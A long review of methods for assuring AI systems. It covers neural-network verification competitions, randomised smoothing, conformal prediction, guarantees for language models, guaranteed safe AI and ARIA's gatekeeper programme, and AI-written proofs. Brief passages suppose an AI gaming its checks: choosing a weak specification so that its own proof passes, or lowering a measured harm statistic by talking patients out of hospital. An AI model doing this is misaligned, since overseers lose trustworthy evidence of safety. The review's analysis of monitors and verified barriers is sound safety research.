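The 94% is a share of problems that researchers proposed themselves and tried to make difficult but feasible, so it doesn't show what share of the properties that matter an engineer could settle. Nearly a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the winner's share falls to 91%. But the organisers of the photograph test had left out images that a basic method could verify, so the winner would have done better on a random selection.

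A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tool settled all 18 problems on an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of these problems allowed only one pixel to change. The same tool settled only 62.5% of the problems on two transformers, the type of network behind language models, although neither had more than 76,000 parameters. Transformers contain more kinds of curved functions than ReLU networks, and these functions are harder to bound with straight lines.

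The National Academies judged in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind current perception models. The newer results narrow this gap only a little. GPT-3, now an old model, has over a thousand times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition.

### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is also a program, and an error in it can produce an invalid proof that gives false reassurance. The competition therefore deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. In 2026 the organisers still counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner.

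The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems. This suggests that AI can speed up the development of verifiers, but an engineer who relies on such a program needs a way to check its proofs.

The competition's organisers test for false proofs with problems whose answers they already know. One set in the 2025 competition consisted of 50 false properties, each with a counterexample designed to be hard to find. The verifier CORA reported 18 of them as proved, and NeuralSAT reported 12. Ordinary problems might never have exposed these errors, because when no tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the property is true.

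Rounding causes another difficulty. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of each multiplication. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, the organisers therefore decided to check all counterexamples with the same software. This makes the results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues concede that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the software. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than the car needs.

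In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to write out its proofs. A much simpler program could then check them, and engineers would have to trust only the checker.

### Small changes and real ones

Most of the properties in the competition concern changes much smaller than those a car encounters. In the test with indoor objects, the camera turns by up to about 0.00025 degrees or moves by up to about ten micrometres, a distance a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a microsecond.

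*Science of Safe AI* criticises such threat models as narrow and artificial, since cameras in practice have to cope with rain, fog and objects that people have altered. The National Academies agree that a few simple pixel changes often can't describe a change in the weather. They suggest training a second network to generate realistic changes and then verifying both networks together. The competition tests this idea with a generator that slants handwritten digits. The best tools settled all 72 problems and proved 64 of the properties. But such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so a camera could still fail in real fog that looks different from generated fog.

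The test with medical sentences has a similar gap. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers misspell and reword the sentence, and draw the smallest box that contains the numbers for all these versions. The verifier checks whether a small network gives every point in the box the same class. It found counterexamples for 61% of the boxes in the combined test, which also included questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any possible sentence, and the box may exclude wordings that the researchers didn't think of. The network only classifies sentences, so its designers suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger models, but a filter that recognises a dangerous question doesn't ensure that the larger model answers it correctly.

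Proofs about controllers come closer to safety. In one test, the verifier must show that a system, such as a drone that must brake before it hits the ceiling, stays in its safe set for every state within set limits. These systems have only two to six state variables. In another test, the verifier must determine whether a network can keep a drone stable. In 2026, the winning verifier settled all 80 problems in this test, 68 of them with proofs. But the test represents the drone with a small neural network that researchers trained to imitate how a real drone moves, so the proofs are relevant to a real drone only to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

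A related competition covers only closed loops, in which the network's output affects its next input. Sasaki et al., who report its 2026 results, regard it as a complement to VNN-COMP, which covers networks on their own. A closed-loop proof can support the claim that two aircraft will not collide, whereas the ACAS Xu checks support only the claim that the network gives the right advice at a given moment.

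Proving any of these properties does not prove that a network will do no harm. A proof that slight pixel changes won't alter a label doesn't even establish that the label is right, because a network that always answered "no pedestrian" would pass every test of this kind.

### Certified accuracy and randomised smoothing

Researchers exclude such useless networks by measuring certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which they can prove that no allowed change alters the label.

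Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks whose developers trained them to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the best certified accuracy was 66% when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its range. The same network labelled 84% of unaltered images correctly. For changes of up to 8/255, the best network had a certified accuracy of 35% and an ordinary accuracy of 57%. Ordinary networks label well over 95% of these images correctly, so developers currently give up much accuracy to get a proof. The proofs are also slow, and α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of the 60,000 checks even with 1,000 seconds for each.

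Randomised smoothing, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to analyse the network's insides. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter described it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and runs the network on all of them. It then returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. An attacker can't change the system's answer with any alteration shorter than

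R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.99 into about 2.33 and 0.01 into about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula works because the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the altered one. If the attacker moves the image by a distance r, the probability of the winning label can fall from p_A to no less than

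Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

whatever the network does. At r = 1.16 this is Φ(2.33 − 2.33) = Φ(0) = 50%, and up to that point the label still wins. Nothing in the argument depends on the network's size, so researchers can use it with models that no verifier could handle.

The distance r is the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the pixel values. A typical ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, which we can scale from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker could change one value from darkest to brightest, or change every value by 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Putting a sticker on a stop sign would almost certainly change the image by more than this radius.

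The certificate also depends on an estimate of p_A. Cohen and his colleagues ran the network 100,000 times per image to obtain a certificate that was valid with 99.9% confidence. It is a worst-case guarantee about the attacker's changes, but it rests on statistical evidence. Certifying every image in a car that takes 30 images a second would require running the network three million times a second.

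More noise increases R if p_A stays the same, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for a radius of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023) by using an existing image-generation model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. For a radius of 1, they reached 54%. Better general-purpose models can therefore improve guarantees of this kind, but 29% of images still lacked a certified correct prediction at the smaller radius.

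### Conformal prediction

A doctor may care less about attackers than about how much to trust a model's diagnosis. Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a list that contains the correct answer with a chosen probability. The National Academies illustrate this with three photographs of a fox squirrel, each with a list of possible labels and a 99% guarantee.

Suppose a hospital has a model that assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis, and wants to use it to produce a list of diagnoses that omits the right one in at most 10% of cases. The hospital needs a set of patients, say 99, whose diagnoses it knows and whose records the developers didn't use to train the model.

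1. For each of these patients, the hospital calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. In general, for n patients and an error target α, it takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new patient, it gives every possible diagnosis a score in the same way and lists those that don't exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

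If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list contains the correct diagnosis. This holds however bad the model is, but a poor model produces longer lists, which are less useful to a doctor.

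The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 90% of patients are adults and 10% are children, and the list contains the right diagnosis for 95% of the adults and 45% of the children. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, but it would mislead the parents of a sick child. The hospital could set a separate threshold for children if it had enough of them among its past patients. But Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* that no method can guarantee useful coverage for each possible patient without further assumptions.

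The 90% is also an average over the choice of the 99 patients. With an unlucky selection, the threshold will be too low. A hospital that wanted to be 95% confident about its own threshold could claim coverage of only about 85%. With more patients, it could claim coverage closer to 90%.

The method also does not avoid the difficulty of measuring rare failures. For an error target of one in a billion, the hospital would need about a billion past patients. With fewer, the position given by the formula is beyond the end of the ranking, so the list has to include every diagnosis.

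The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift. If another hospital's patients are harder to diagnose, the correct diagnosis may exceed the old threshold in 25% of cases instead of 10%, and the calculation will not show this. *Science of Safe AI* warns that every new patient may differ from the training data in some respect. The National Academies want developers to calibrate uncertainty for the conditions in which people use the system. Self-driving cars can be recalibrated continuously, because they record within seconds where a pedestrian actually went. A hospital may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis, and a chatbot's developer may never find out whether an answer was correct.

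### Guarantees for language models

Researchers have had to adapt conformal prediction for chatbots, because a chatbot's answer isn't a choice from a fixed list. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) split each answer into separate claims and gave each claim a confidence score. They used answers that people had checked to set a threshold, then deleted the claims that scored below it. In their experiments, they could guarantee that 80–90% of the shortened answers contained no false claims, while keeping most of the original text.

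These bounds are useful for an encyclopaedia article but weak for medical advice, where one answer in ten could still contain a mistake. In *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (2024), John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès also pointed out that such a filter can vary in reliability with the topic and may delete many true claims. They developed a method that adapts to the topic and tested it on medical questions, among others. But no filter of this kind can add a missing warning. If a dizzy patient needs to go to hospital and the model never wrote that, the answer can be dangerous even if every remaining sentence is true.

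Other researchers have tried to bound what a model will write under any prompt, including an attacker's. Cornelius Emde, Alasdair Paren and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shh, Don't Say That!* for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about tax. They trained a small second model, G, only on texts about the permitted subject. The main model, L, proposes an answer y to the prompt x, and the system accepts it only if

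L(y|x) ≤ c × G(y)

where c is a limit that the developer sets and that can depend on the answer's length. Otherwise the system tries again, up to T times, and then refuses. The probability that a user receives the text y is therefore at most

T × c × G(y)

The prompt x doesn't appear in this bound, so an attacker can't get around it by changing the prompt. If G gives a particular set of bomb-making instructions a probability of 10⁻³⁰, c is 10¹⁰ and T is 5, the probability that a user receives that exact text is at most 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

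This is a strong guarantee about a single text. But the same instructions can be worded in a vast number of ways, and the bounds for all of them could add up to more than 1, which would guarantee nothing. The method also works only if harmful texts lie outside the permitted subject. "Lie down in a dark room" is an ordinary thing for a medical chatbot to write, so G would give it a fairly high probability whether or not the patient had a brain haemorrhage.

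*BEAVER* (2025) instead fixes the prompt and bounds the probability that a model's answer will break a given rule. It works through the possible answers, starting with the most likely, and adds up the probabilities of those that obey the rule and those that break it. If the answers checked so far cover 95% of the total probability, including 2% from answers that break the rule, the true rate must lie between 2% and 7%, with no sampling error. But the rule must be one that a program can check, such as "contains no private email address", and long answers have so many possible wordings that much of the probability may remain unexplored. The result also covers only one prompt, while patients can describe a headache in countless ways.

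*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025) gives guarantees that cover whole conversations but are only statistical. The researchers defined probability distributions over sequences of related questions, sampled conversations from them and calculated confidence intervals for how often a model gave a catastrophic answer. For the worst model, the lower bound reached 70%, which in effect certified that the model was dangerous. A high lower bound is informative even if real users ask different questions, because it shows that a simple way of choosing questions makes the model fail. A very low upper bound would be much less informative, since an attacker doesn't have to choose questions from the researchers' distributions.

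## Specifications, world models and guaranteed safe AI

A proof is only as good as the statement it proves. For some systems that statement is easy to write. Engineers can express the rule that a quadrotor must never touch a ceiling 3 metres up as

G (h < 3)

Here h is the drone's height in metres and G means "at all times". The formula belongs to temporal logic, a mathematical language for describing how a system may change over time. Another operator, F, means "at some point from now on" and can carry a deadline. An engineer who wants a delivery robot to clear the way within ten seconds could write

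G (blocking → F≤10 ¬blocking)

Whenever the robot blocks someone, it must stop doing so within ten seconds. A computer can check both rules because it can calculate heights and positions.

The rule for a medical chatbot looks just as short:

G ¬harmed(user)

But nobody has defined "harmed" in a way that a computer can evaluate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is difficult. Whether advice harms a patient can depend on many facts about the patient and the world, so the definition needs a very detailed model of both. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it "believes" is harmful, but they have no reliable way to find out what an opaque model believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases, even when they know all the facts.

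The paper offers a draft definition of harm. It assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation a default utility, the level one would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and another action would have led to a better one. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient with a brain haemorrhage to see a doctor in the morning, and the patient ends up at 0.6. Calling an ambulance would have led to 0.9, and having no chatbot to 0.5. The chatbot did no harm if the default is the outcome without it, but it did if the default is what a competent nurse would have achieved, say 0.8. The definition is precise, but someone still has to choose the default, and that choice can determine whether an action counts as harmful.

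Developers could replace harm with something easier to measure, such as the number of users who later receive emergency treatment. That number might work as a statistic, but it could be a disastrous target for a capable AI system, which could lower it by talking people out of going to hospital. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, and it means that a specification has to be more accurate the harder a system optimises for it.

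### Specifying a car instead of its camera

Learned perception poses a milder form of the same difficulty. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* identifies five obstacles to verifying AI, including formal specification and modelling the environment. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for designing and analysing AI-based systems, calls it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a perception component.

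Engineers can avoid defining what a pedestrian looks like by specifying what the whole system must do. For a car, they can state in terms of positions and speeds that it must not hit anyone, then work out which of the camera's errors matter. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, plus about 6 metres if it takes 0.4 seconds to react. The camera may therefore miss a pedestrian who is 60 metres away, but the car must detect her by the time she is 20 metres away.

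They do have to describe the car's surroundings, however. Wing writes the claim that a system M has a property P in an environment E as

E, M ⊨ P

System-level specification makes P easier to write, but most of the difficulty then lies in specifying E. For a car in city traffic, E has to cover everyone who might step into the road and everything that might hide them from the camera. *VERIFAI* points out that engineers may not know which people and robots are nearby, let alone what they intend to do. The toolkit therefore describes traffic scenes in a probabilistic programming language, and a simulator turns these descriptions into camera images.

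### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues build their proposal around this division. Its 17 authors include Seshia, Wing and Clark Barrett, one of the researchers behind Reluplex. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for any approach that combines three components:

- A world model takes the state of the world and an action, and returns what could happen next.
- A safety specification gives the AI system's behaviour in that world a score from 0 to 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
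- A verifier calculates or bounds this score and provides evidence that others can check.

The world model can return a set of probability distributions instead of one. This lets engineers separate risks they can quantify from things they don't know. A model of a car on a street might assign a 2% chance to rain, but only limit a pedestrian's speed to 3 metres per second in any direction, without assigning probabilities to her movements. The verifier then has to show that the car is safe whatever she does within that limit.

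The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | Levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | Opaque simulator (1); learned causal models, tested against human ones (2); causal models that experts have fully audited (3); models proved to agree with the laws of physics (4) | No model needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
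| Specification (0–7) | None | Human judges' intuitions (1); ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets (2); hand-written rules for limited properties (3); logic that uses learned concepts (4); AI-written parts that people audit (5); hand-written rules for comprehensive properties (6) | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Tests of increasing rigour (1–3); automated searches for failures (4–5); methods that would cover every case if they ran forever (6–7); known bounds on what a finite run has missed (8); a sound bound on the probability of failure (9) | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

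Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees, but they don't require the top level for every component. A car's specification, for example, doesn't need to capture all human wishes, which would require settling most of moral philosophy. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a rougher one of the people around it.

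### Balancing an electricity grid

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) considered electricity grids as an early application, and a simplified grid shows how the components fit together. Suppose an AI controller decides every hour which power stations run and how much battery power to hold in reserve. The grid's frequency should be about 50 hertz. It falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand:

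rate of change of frequency = (supply − demand)/k

In this example, k is 8 when power is measured in gigawatts and time in seconds. The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

The world model contains this equation and some assumptions. The largest power station supplies 2 gigawatts, and any one station may fail at any moment. The model assigns no probability to a single failure, so the verifier must assume that one can happen at the worst time. The probability that two stations fail in the same hour is at most one in ten million. The batteries take one second to respond, and the frequency starts no lower than 49.8 hertz.

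If the largest station fails, the frequency drops by 2/8 = 0.25 hertz in the second before the batteries respond. It reaches 49.55 hertz, just inside the limit, and a reserve of 2 gigawatts stops the fall there. The verifier can therefore approve any plan that keeps at least 2 gigawatts in reserve. If the controller proposes a cheaper plan with only 1 gigawatt, the frequency would keep falling at 0.125 hertz per second, so the verifier rejects the plan before it takes effect. This check doesn't depend on how the controller produces its plans, so the controller can be an opaque network.

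Two risks remain. Two stations might fail together, or the world model might be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a system that someone has proved safe will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If q is the chance of a double failure in any hour, the probability of leaving the safe range is at most

nq + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

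A year has 8,760 hours, so with q = 10⁻⁷ and ε = 10⁻⁶, the two parts come to about 0.09% and 0.87% a year, or roughly 1% in total. Errors in the model contribute ten times as much as the failures it describes. Nobody could confirm this value of ε by watching the grid, because the 3/n rule would require about 340 years without a surprise. Although the proof is exact, the final figure depends on an expert's judgment of the model.

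Engineers can reduce this dependence by monitoring the grid and switching to a cautious backup controller when measurements depart from the model's predictions. In one such design, the verifier only has to show, over the next couple of steps, that the backup controller could still bring the grid back to safety, rather than that the AI controller is safe indefinitely. If those steps would take the grid beyond the backup's ability to recover it, the backup takes over first.

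The specification is also harder to write than a frequency range suggests. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of ARIA's programme, gives the example of a limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Comparing the AI with doing nothing makes sense for a robot, but a grid soon fails if nobody controls it. If "nothing" meant an uncontrolled grid, almost no blackout would count against the AI. A fairer comparison would be with the operators the AI replaces.

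### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) disputes nearly every step of this programme. Its basic premise is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs in the code wouldn't make the software fail, but proved nothing about the parachute, the atmosphere or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

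Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, replied to Dickson and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that every guarantee concerns a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, not exact. A sound model includes everything that could really happen. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. This is a good answer for the grid, where engineers know the equations and can leave a margin for what they don't know.

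This approach works less well for people and other living things. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting conditions would be no easier. When Google's scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

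Ammann replies that safety doesn't require such precision. To guarantee that a virus can't infect anyone, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. A model this cautious would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The argument weakens Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would be enough. But it replaces "this DNA is harmless" with the narrower claim "this virus can't enter human cells", and Dickson also mentions DNA that someone inserts into a cell with gene-editing tools. Ammann admits that the complete scheme is beyond current capabilities.

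Human minds are even harder to model. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. The model "a person may do anything" is certainly sound, but it could only be used to prove a chatbot safe if the chatbot never answered. Dickson raises a similar problem with misinformation. The developer can't know who will read a chatbot's answer, so it's unclear whose mind to model, and even a true statement can mislead someone out of context.

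The two sides largely agree on this point. Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI promising for chatbots, because language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The approach suits problems that scientists understand well and that don't depend on what particular individuals do. An electricity grid qualifies because individual habits partly cancel out. If each household's use varies independently by 50%, the average over a million households varies by only 0.05%. Households aren't fully independent, since they all turn on the heating in the same cold spell, but engineers can include the weather in the model. The examples in the original paper were more ambitious and included a medical diagnosis agent with "a model of the human body" as part of its world model.

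Critics also object to the word "guarantee". Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as part of a broader portfolio but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Dickson thinks the proponents are promising a failure rate of zero, which estimates can never establish. Ammann answers that a proof can also put an upper limit on the probability of failure, such as a chance of at most 1% that a component overheats. The paper's own definition allows this, so Dickson's description is too strong. Another reader comments that runtime monitoring is pointless if one really has a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about the world, and the monitor is there to detect when they stop being true.

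Dalrymple and colleagues defend their approach more generally by arguing that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The first point is persuasive. The second seems weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. A model that is good enough for the attacker may also be too complicated for people to audit.

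Even a correct proof might describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson notes that a buyer can't easily tell whether a DNA synthesiser matches its proof in every circuit, and that a chatbot's users can't inspect the computer running it. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help with individual machines but would require the buyer to trust the hardware too.

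### ARIA's change of course

ARIA turned these ideas into a research programme, Safeguarded AI, which it says has £59 million in funding. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published its founding thesis in February 2024. He wanted to show that frontier AI could help people build a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act only within verified limits. One strand would develop a language and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A second would adapt AI models to write these, and would train controllers that a verifier could check. A third would apply the results to problems such as balancing electricity grids or planning clinical trials.

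Dalrymple hoped that a convincing demonstration would change what governments and companies thought possible. If they believed that this route could make advanced AI safe within 15 years, and would yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way, it might be rational for them to agree to take it together.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop. He already thought he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, and he quickly agreed when the agency's chief technology officer suggested ending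 the process at once.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026 redirects the £18 million to tools and gives a second reason for the change, which is that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. Ammann is now programme director, and ARIA has made Dalrymple a technical adviser. The work is due to end in late 2027.

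The new thesis prioritises cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, provides some evidence that verified software can withstand real attackers. Its formally verified components held up under sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. ARIA also wants to store models, specifications and proofs in a database that many AI agents can use at the same time, and that can reject any new entry submitted without a valid proof.

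Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for writing proofs. But the cancelled strand was also supposed to produce a neural controller with a verified limit on the probability of harm, and better theorem provers don't automatically provide one. The programme still lists power grids and neural controllers among its later applications, but its emphasis has moved from limiting what an AI system does to using AI to build secure software, which is more achievable but leaves much of the original question open.

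### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Formal verification of software used to be slow. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), seL4, a small operating-system kernel verified in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

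Claude's proofs concern security properties of the compiled code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Typically, the researchers take a test program that uses one of the libraries and compile it for RISC-V, a type of processor. The proof shows that this program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. If the limit were 100 bytes, there would be about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs, too many to test. Memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, are a common way for attackers to take over a computer. In some cases a bug made the property false, and Claude had to fix it before proving the property.

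The proofs cover only one type of processor and programs that do one thing at a time. They don't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the test program never uses. They also don't show that the library gives the right answer. A library for medical images could be free of memory errors and still swap a patient's left and right lungs. The seL4 proof established a much stronger property, that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. Comparing 20 person-years for one kernel with 123 libraries therefore exaggerates how much the work needed for the same kind of proof has fallen. Still, before 2026 hardly anyone would have tried to prove even the simpler property for so many libraries.

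Security firms are extending the method to x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V processors and harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes their proof, which covers a complete Linux program. The firms combined AI models with expert guidance. They verify the compiled program instead of its source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

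### When proofs are cheap

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the size of Anthropic's project in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Nobody could read either amount, so people rely on a proof checker, but the checker can't establish whether Claude proved the right thing.

Suppose an AI writes a program that calculates drug doses, along with a proof that the program never exceeds the maximum dose. A program that always answers zero satisfies this specification. A better specification would also set a minimum dose for each patient, but it would still be wrong if it assumed weights in kilograms and the hospital entered them in pounds. The proof would be valid in both cases. Dalrymple expects AI systems to find it harder to cheat on proofs than on tests, since a proof has to cover every case. That is true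 of the proof itself, but an AI that writes its own specification can make the proof easier by choosing a weak one.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an engineer at Anthropic had Claude translate some of the company's code into formal languages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells help with those choices, but ARIA reached the same conclusion. Ammann's thesis calls for tools that help people find gaps in a specification, for instance by showing them surprising behaviour it allows.

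The results so far support both sides of the earlier dispute. Ammann predicted that AI would soon make formal verification of software much cheaper. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs, but doubted it would help as much with modelling the world and specifying what people want. Claude's proofs avoid most of that harder work, because a processor's instructions already have precise definitions and "no memory error" means the same thing in every library.

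Verifying software that an AI wrote is also different from verifying the AI. A program doesn't change once Claude has finished it, so a proof about it holds whatever Claude's abilities or intentions were, but the proof doesn't cover anything Claude writes next. Engineers could prove that the software running a medical chatbot multiplies every number correctly and never crashes, and the chatbot could still tell a patient with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room. They could also verify a barrier that stops the chatbot from changing hospital records, and it would hold even if the chatbot behaved badly, provided that the barrier's specification covered every route to the records.

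## Safety in training and in the surrounding system

Engineers can make a system safer without proving anything about its neural network. They can train the network with safety as a goal, or they can build the rest of the system so that the network's mistakes do little harm. Aircraft designers have long used the second approach for other components, because they assume any part may fail.

### Three ways to train for safety

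*Science of Safe AI* asks whether developers should treat safety as a term in the loss, a constraint or a choice of architecture. Take a delivery robot that learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. If its developers treat safety as a loss term, they subtract a penalty from its reward:

reward − λ × cost

Suppose the robot gains 1 point for each delivery and loses 50 for each collision. It then scores highest on average by taking any shortcut that allows one more delivery and adds less than 2 percentage points to the risk of a collision. This threshold follows from the size of the penalty, though nobody decided that the added risk was acceptable.

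With a constraint, the developers choose the acceptable level directly:

maximise E[Σₜ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t of a trip, E is the average over many trips, and d is the limit. Many training programs enforce the limit by automatically raising the penalty λ while the average cost is above d and lowering it when the cost falls below d.

A limit on average cost still permits rare disasters. Suppose the limit d is 0.01 per trip. One robot causes a bump with a cost of 1 on every hundredth trip, and another causes a disaster with a cost of 10,000 once in a million trips. Both have an average cost of 0.01, so both meet the limit. Developers could instead limit the average cost of the worst 1% of trips, but that average is 1 for both robots. A limit on the worst millionth would distinguish them, but the robot would need millions of practice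 trips to learn from even a few such disasters.

The third option is to build the network so that it can't choose a forbidden action. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) compares this option with constrained training on 3,000 test missions. When each program took its most probable action, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS, which used constrained training, each broke the rules in 12 missions. HardNet-PPO, which could choose only from a certified set of actions, broke them in 16. When the programs instead picked actions at random according to their probabilities, as they do during training, PPO-Lag broke the rules in 174 missions, FOCOPS in 87 and HardNet-PPO in 19. Constrained training had made the most probable action safe in nearly all missions but had left some probability on unsafe actions.

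An architecture can prevent accidents without making a network competent. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a final layer corrects any acceleration that could send a drone into the wall of a maze. An untrained network hit a wall on every flight without this layer, while the drone with the layer touched no walls but never reached its goal. Results also depend on whether the layer is present during training. In one maze, a network trained with the layer still commanded forward acceleration before a narrow bend, but the layer slowed the drone and it finished the route. When the layer was added only after training, the drone came to a halt.

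### Combining networks with written rules

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. In a self-driving car, a network might turn a camera image into an entry such as "pedestrian, 18 metres ahead, 80% certain", and a written rule would make the car brake if anyone might be within its stopping distance. Engineers can read and verify the rule, but they can't do the same for the network.

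The rule is useless if the network leaves the pedestrian out of the list. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) therefore want the interface between the two parts to carry each label along with the evidence for it, how long it stays valid and how uncertain it is. The interface should also allow the answer "unknown". They would let foundation models help build this description of the world but not control the vehicle directly.

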